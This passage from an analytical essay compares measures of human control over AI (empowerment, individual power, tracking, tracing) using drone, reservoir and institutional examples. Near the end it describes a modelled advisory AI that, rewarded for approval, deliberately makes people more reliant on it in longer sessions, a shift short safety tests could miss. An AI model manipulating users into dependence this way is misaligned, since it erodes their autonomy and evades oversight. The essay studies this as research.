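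Heitzig and Potham can reply that their full measure also includes the children's power, which a strike would destroy, and that it gives the most weight to people with the least power. The measure probably gives the right verdict on the school, but many moral reasons don't concern how much power anyone has. If the commander's government agrees to a ceasefire, striking an enemy post would take the same power from the same soldiers as it would have an hour earlier, but there is now a new reason not to strike. An engineer could add "keep the ceasefire" to the list of goals, since Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals that restrict a whole course of events, but it would be one goal among many, and the formula would give it no priority.

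People can also keep their capacity to influence outcomes while the outcomes stop reflecting their reasons. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values a forest but, short of time, asks an AI to write a public comment on plans to clear it. The comment misrepresents the person's view. The person could have written their own comment, so they have lost no capacity. Sharma and colleagues therefore define the kind of disempowerment they study in terms of "outcomes, not capacities".

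### What the measures omit about understanding

None of these measures covers tracing. A model of human behaviour can include what a person knows about a machine, since that knowledge affects which goals they can attain, but it can't show whether the person recognises that others may hold them responsible. Two commanders who press the same buttons in the same circumstances get the same scores, even if one accepts responsibility for the drone and the other thinks the manufacturer is responsible.

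Douer and Meyer distinguish between role responsibility, which comes from the duties a job assigns, and causal responsibility, which is a person's actual contribution to the outcome. Their measure covers only causal responsibility, averaged over many possible events, so an investigator couldn't use it to decide who should answer for one particular strike. Empowerment and individual power have the same limit, because they describe a person's position before anything has happened.

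Empowerment can still help identify what Douer and Meyer call "responsibility-authority double binds", in which an organisation gives operators a duty without enough authority to carry it out. An operator whose abort command never reaches the drone has no empowerment over the attack, however well she understands the drone and her duty. That is good evidence against blaming her for failing to stop the attack, though she might be to blame for launching it.

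### A guardian that nobody can redirect

Suppose a city lets an automated system manage its reservoirs. The system sends more water to the hospital when patients need it and cuts off the golf courses in a drought, and it would allocate water differently if those needs were different. Its engineers understand it and accept responsibility for it. But they have locked its settings for 30 years, so nobody can change how it weighs one need against another, even if residents vote, protest or sue.

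This guardian seems to meet the tracking and tracing conditions, yet the residents have almost no empowerment over how it shares out the water, though a farmer who plants a thirstier crop may get more. Their empowerment depends on which reasons the guardian tracks. If it responds to what they want and plan, they can influence it by changing their plans, but if it responds only to what they actually need, it can track every relevant reason perfectly and still leave them no choice.

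The two families disagree here because of their origins. Fischer and Ravizza designed guidance control so that a person could have it without any real alternative. Suppose a commander calls off a drone attack because she sees children, and a safety device she doesn't know about would have called it off if she hadn't. Her empowerment over whether the drone strikes is zero, because it won't strike either way. Yet she stopped the attack for her own good reason, and the device never had to act. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, she can be responsible for stopping it, so capacity to influence the outcome isn't strictly necessary for responsible control.

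A defender of tracking could deny that the guardian passes. Over 30 years, people will discover reasons that its engineers never considered, and the guardian won't respond to them because its settings are locked. This reply is convincing for any machine that exists or is likely to exist soon. For such machines, the ability to intervene is part of what makes tracking reliable. The reply fails only if the guardian recognises new reasons as well as people do. Even then, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that it lacks meaningful human control on other grounds, since they claimed only that their conditions were necessary, not that they were sufficient.

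The residents lack a guarantee. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proposes a way to measure such a guarantee for an AI system that can only give advice. The paper defines a person's power as what they can secure whatever the adviser says, when the adviser steers the share of their behaviour that follows its advice. Someone who follows the advice 30% of the time can be sure of acting on their own choice only 70% of the time. The definition draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people with a kind master are still unfree because their comfort depends on the master's will.

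Oberman says a measure of power must capture "steering, not luck". He rejects empowerment partly because subtracting one capacity from another doesn't show how much of what a person could once attain has been lost. His own index of loss counts a benevolent adviser's help toward what the person can attain, so it can stay low even as what the person is guaranteed to attain shrinks. An assessor therefore has to report the guaranteed level separately.

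The log-based floor can detect the guardian too. Suppose residents have 10 possible goals, and the guardian satisfies each of them 80% of the time, whichever one a resident pursues. Compared with the service in the earlier example, assuming that it also offers an 80% chance of every goal, the results are:

| | Responsive service | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining the goal pursued | 80% | 80% |
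| Goals satisfied per run | 1.5 | 8 |
| Individual power, with ζ at 2 | 2.68 bits | 2.68 bits |
| Goal revelation | At least 1.51 bits | 0 |

Individual power depends only on the chance of attaining each goal, so it can't distinguish people who bring about what they want from people who get it without having brought it about. Treating every state of the world as a separate goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, would help because the guardian could no longer satisfy many goals at once. But that brings back the problem of how finely to describe the states.

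Some people would accept the guardian anyway. A resident of a city with corrupt officials and broken pipes might reasonably prefer good water to a say in how the city distributes it. Oberman's worst-case standard also counts a possible harmful turn as a loss of power, however unlikely, so it would classify a patient who always follows an excellent doctor as nearly powerless. The standard makes more sense for a guardian that nobody can dismiss than for a doctor the patient can replace.

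### Losing influence over institutions

The guardian controls one service, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to the economy, culture and government without any machine seizing power. People influence these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, companies need workers, and a ruler who wants to suppress a protest needs police who will obey.

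If AI systems do most of the work, a government depends less on its citizens. One that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies may come to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't rely on their taxes. Automated police wouldn't refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that repairing one institution can strain another. For example, supporting people who have lost their wages makes them more dependent on the government at a time when it needs them less.

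Disempowerment can be absolute, where people struggle to meet basic needs, or relative, where people may live well but lose their influence. Under relative disempowerment, a country might have little crime, efficient services and regular elections, but its citizens could no longer affect the decisions that matter.

This argument concerns what could happen, and its steps are open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one, and notes that such accounts assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, institutions might go on depending on people. Courts, unions and professional bodies might also slow or redirect the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competitive pressures to act on those bodies, so the outcome depends largely on how strong the pressures are.

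Measuring empowerment would reveal some of the loss, but only if researchers measured it for the right people and outcomes. A single voter has very little empowerment to lose. Suppose 101 people decide something by majority, and 100 of them vote at random. By choosing how to vote, the last person can raise the chance of their preferred result from 46% to 54%, which gives them about 0.005 bits of empowerment. All 101 people together have 1 bit. If officials later follow an AI system's recommendation whoever wins, the voters still have 1 bit over who holds office, but none over what the government does.

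Empowerment can fall when people lose a power they haven't used recently, as with the jammed abort command. Soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order have some empowerment even if they haven't received one for decades, and they lose it as soon as machines replace them. Tracking wouldn't reveal the loss immediately, because a benevolent government might keep responding to people's reasons for years.

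Individual power could even rise as political influence disappeared. Suppose the members of a community can together attain 16 private goals, such as travelling or studying, and 4 public ones, such as changing a tax. Their power is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If AI makes them richer, they might be able to attain 64 private goals but no public ones, which would raise their power to 6 bits. Anyone using the measure to monitor disempowerment would have to score public goals separately.

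Tracing might give an earlier warning than any of these. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. A minister who can't understand a law may still have the power to veto it, but the tracing condition is no longer met if nobody else involved understands it either. Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring the complexity of legislation, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That share alone is weak evidence of how much influence people have, because an AI system that makes most of a company's decisions may leave them more influence, if they can readily overrule it, than one that makes a few decisions nobody can undo.

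A single measurement can also miss a gradual change. In Oberman's model, following advice makes a person more likely to follow it next time. Suppose each message closes 10% of the gap between current and full reliance, while 2% of existing reliance fades each round. An inspector who certified the adviser at the start would find no influence on someone who follows none of its advice, but that person would follow about 60% of it after ten rounds and eventually about 83%.

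The length of the relationship also affects what the adviser has reason to do. In Oberman's example, an AI system earns rewards for approval in each round. Its best strategy in a fifteen-round session is to answer questions, but with sixteen rounds it does better by first making the person more reliant on it. The threshold depends on his assumptions, but a safety test made up of short conversations could miss the same change in a real assistant.
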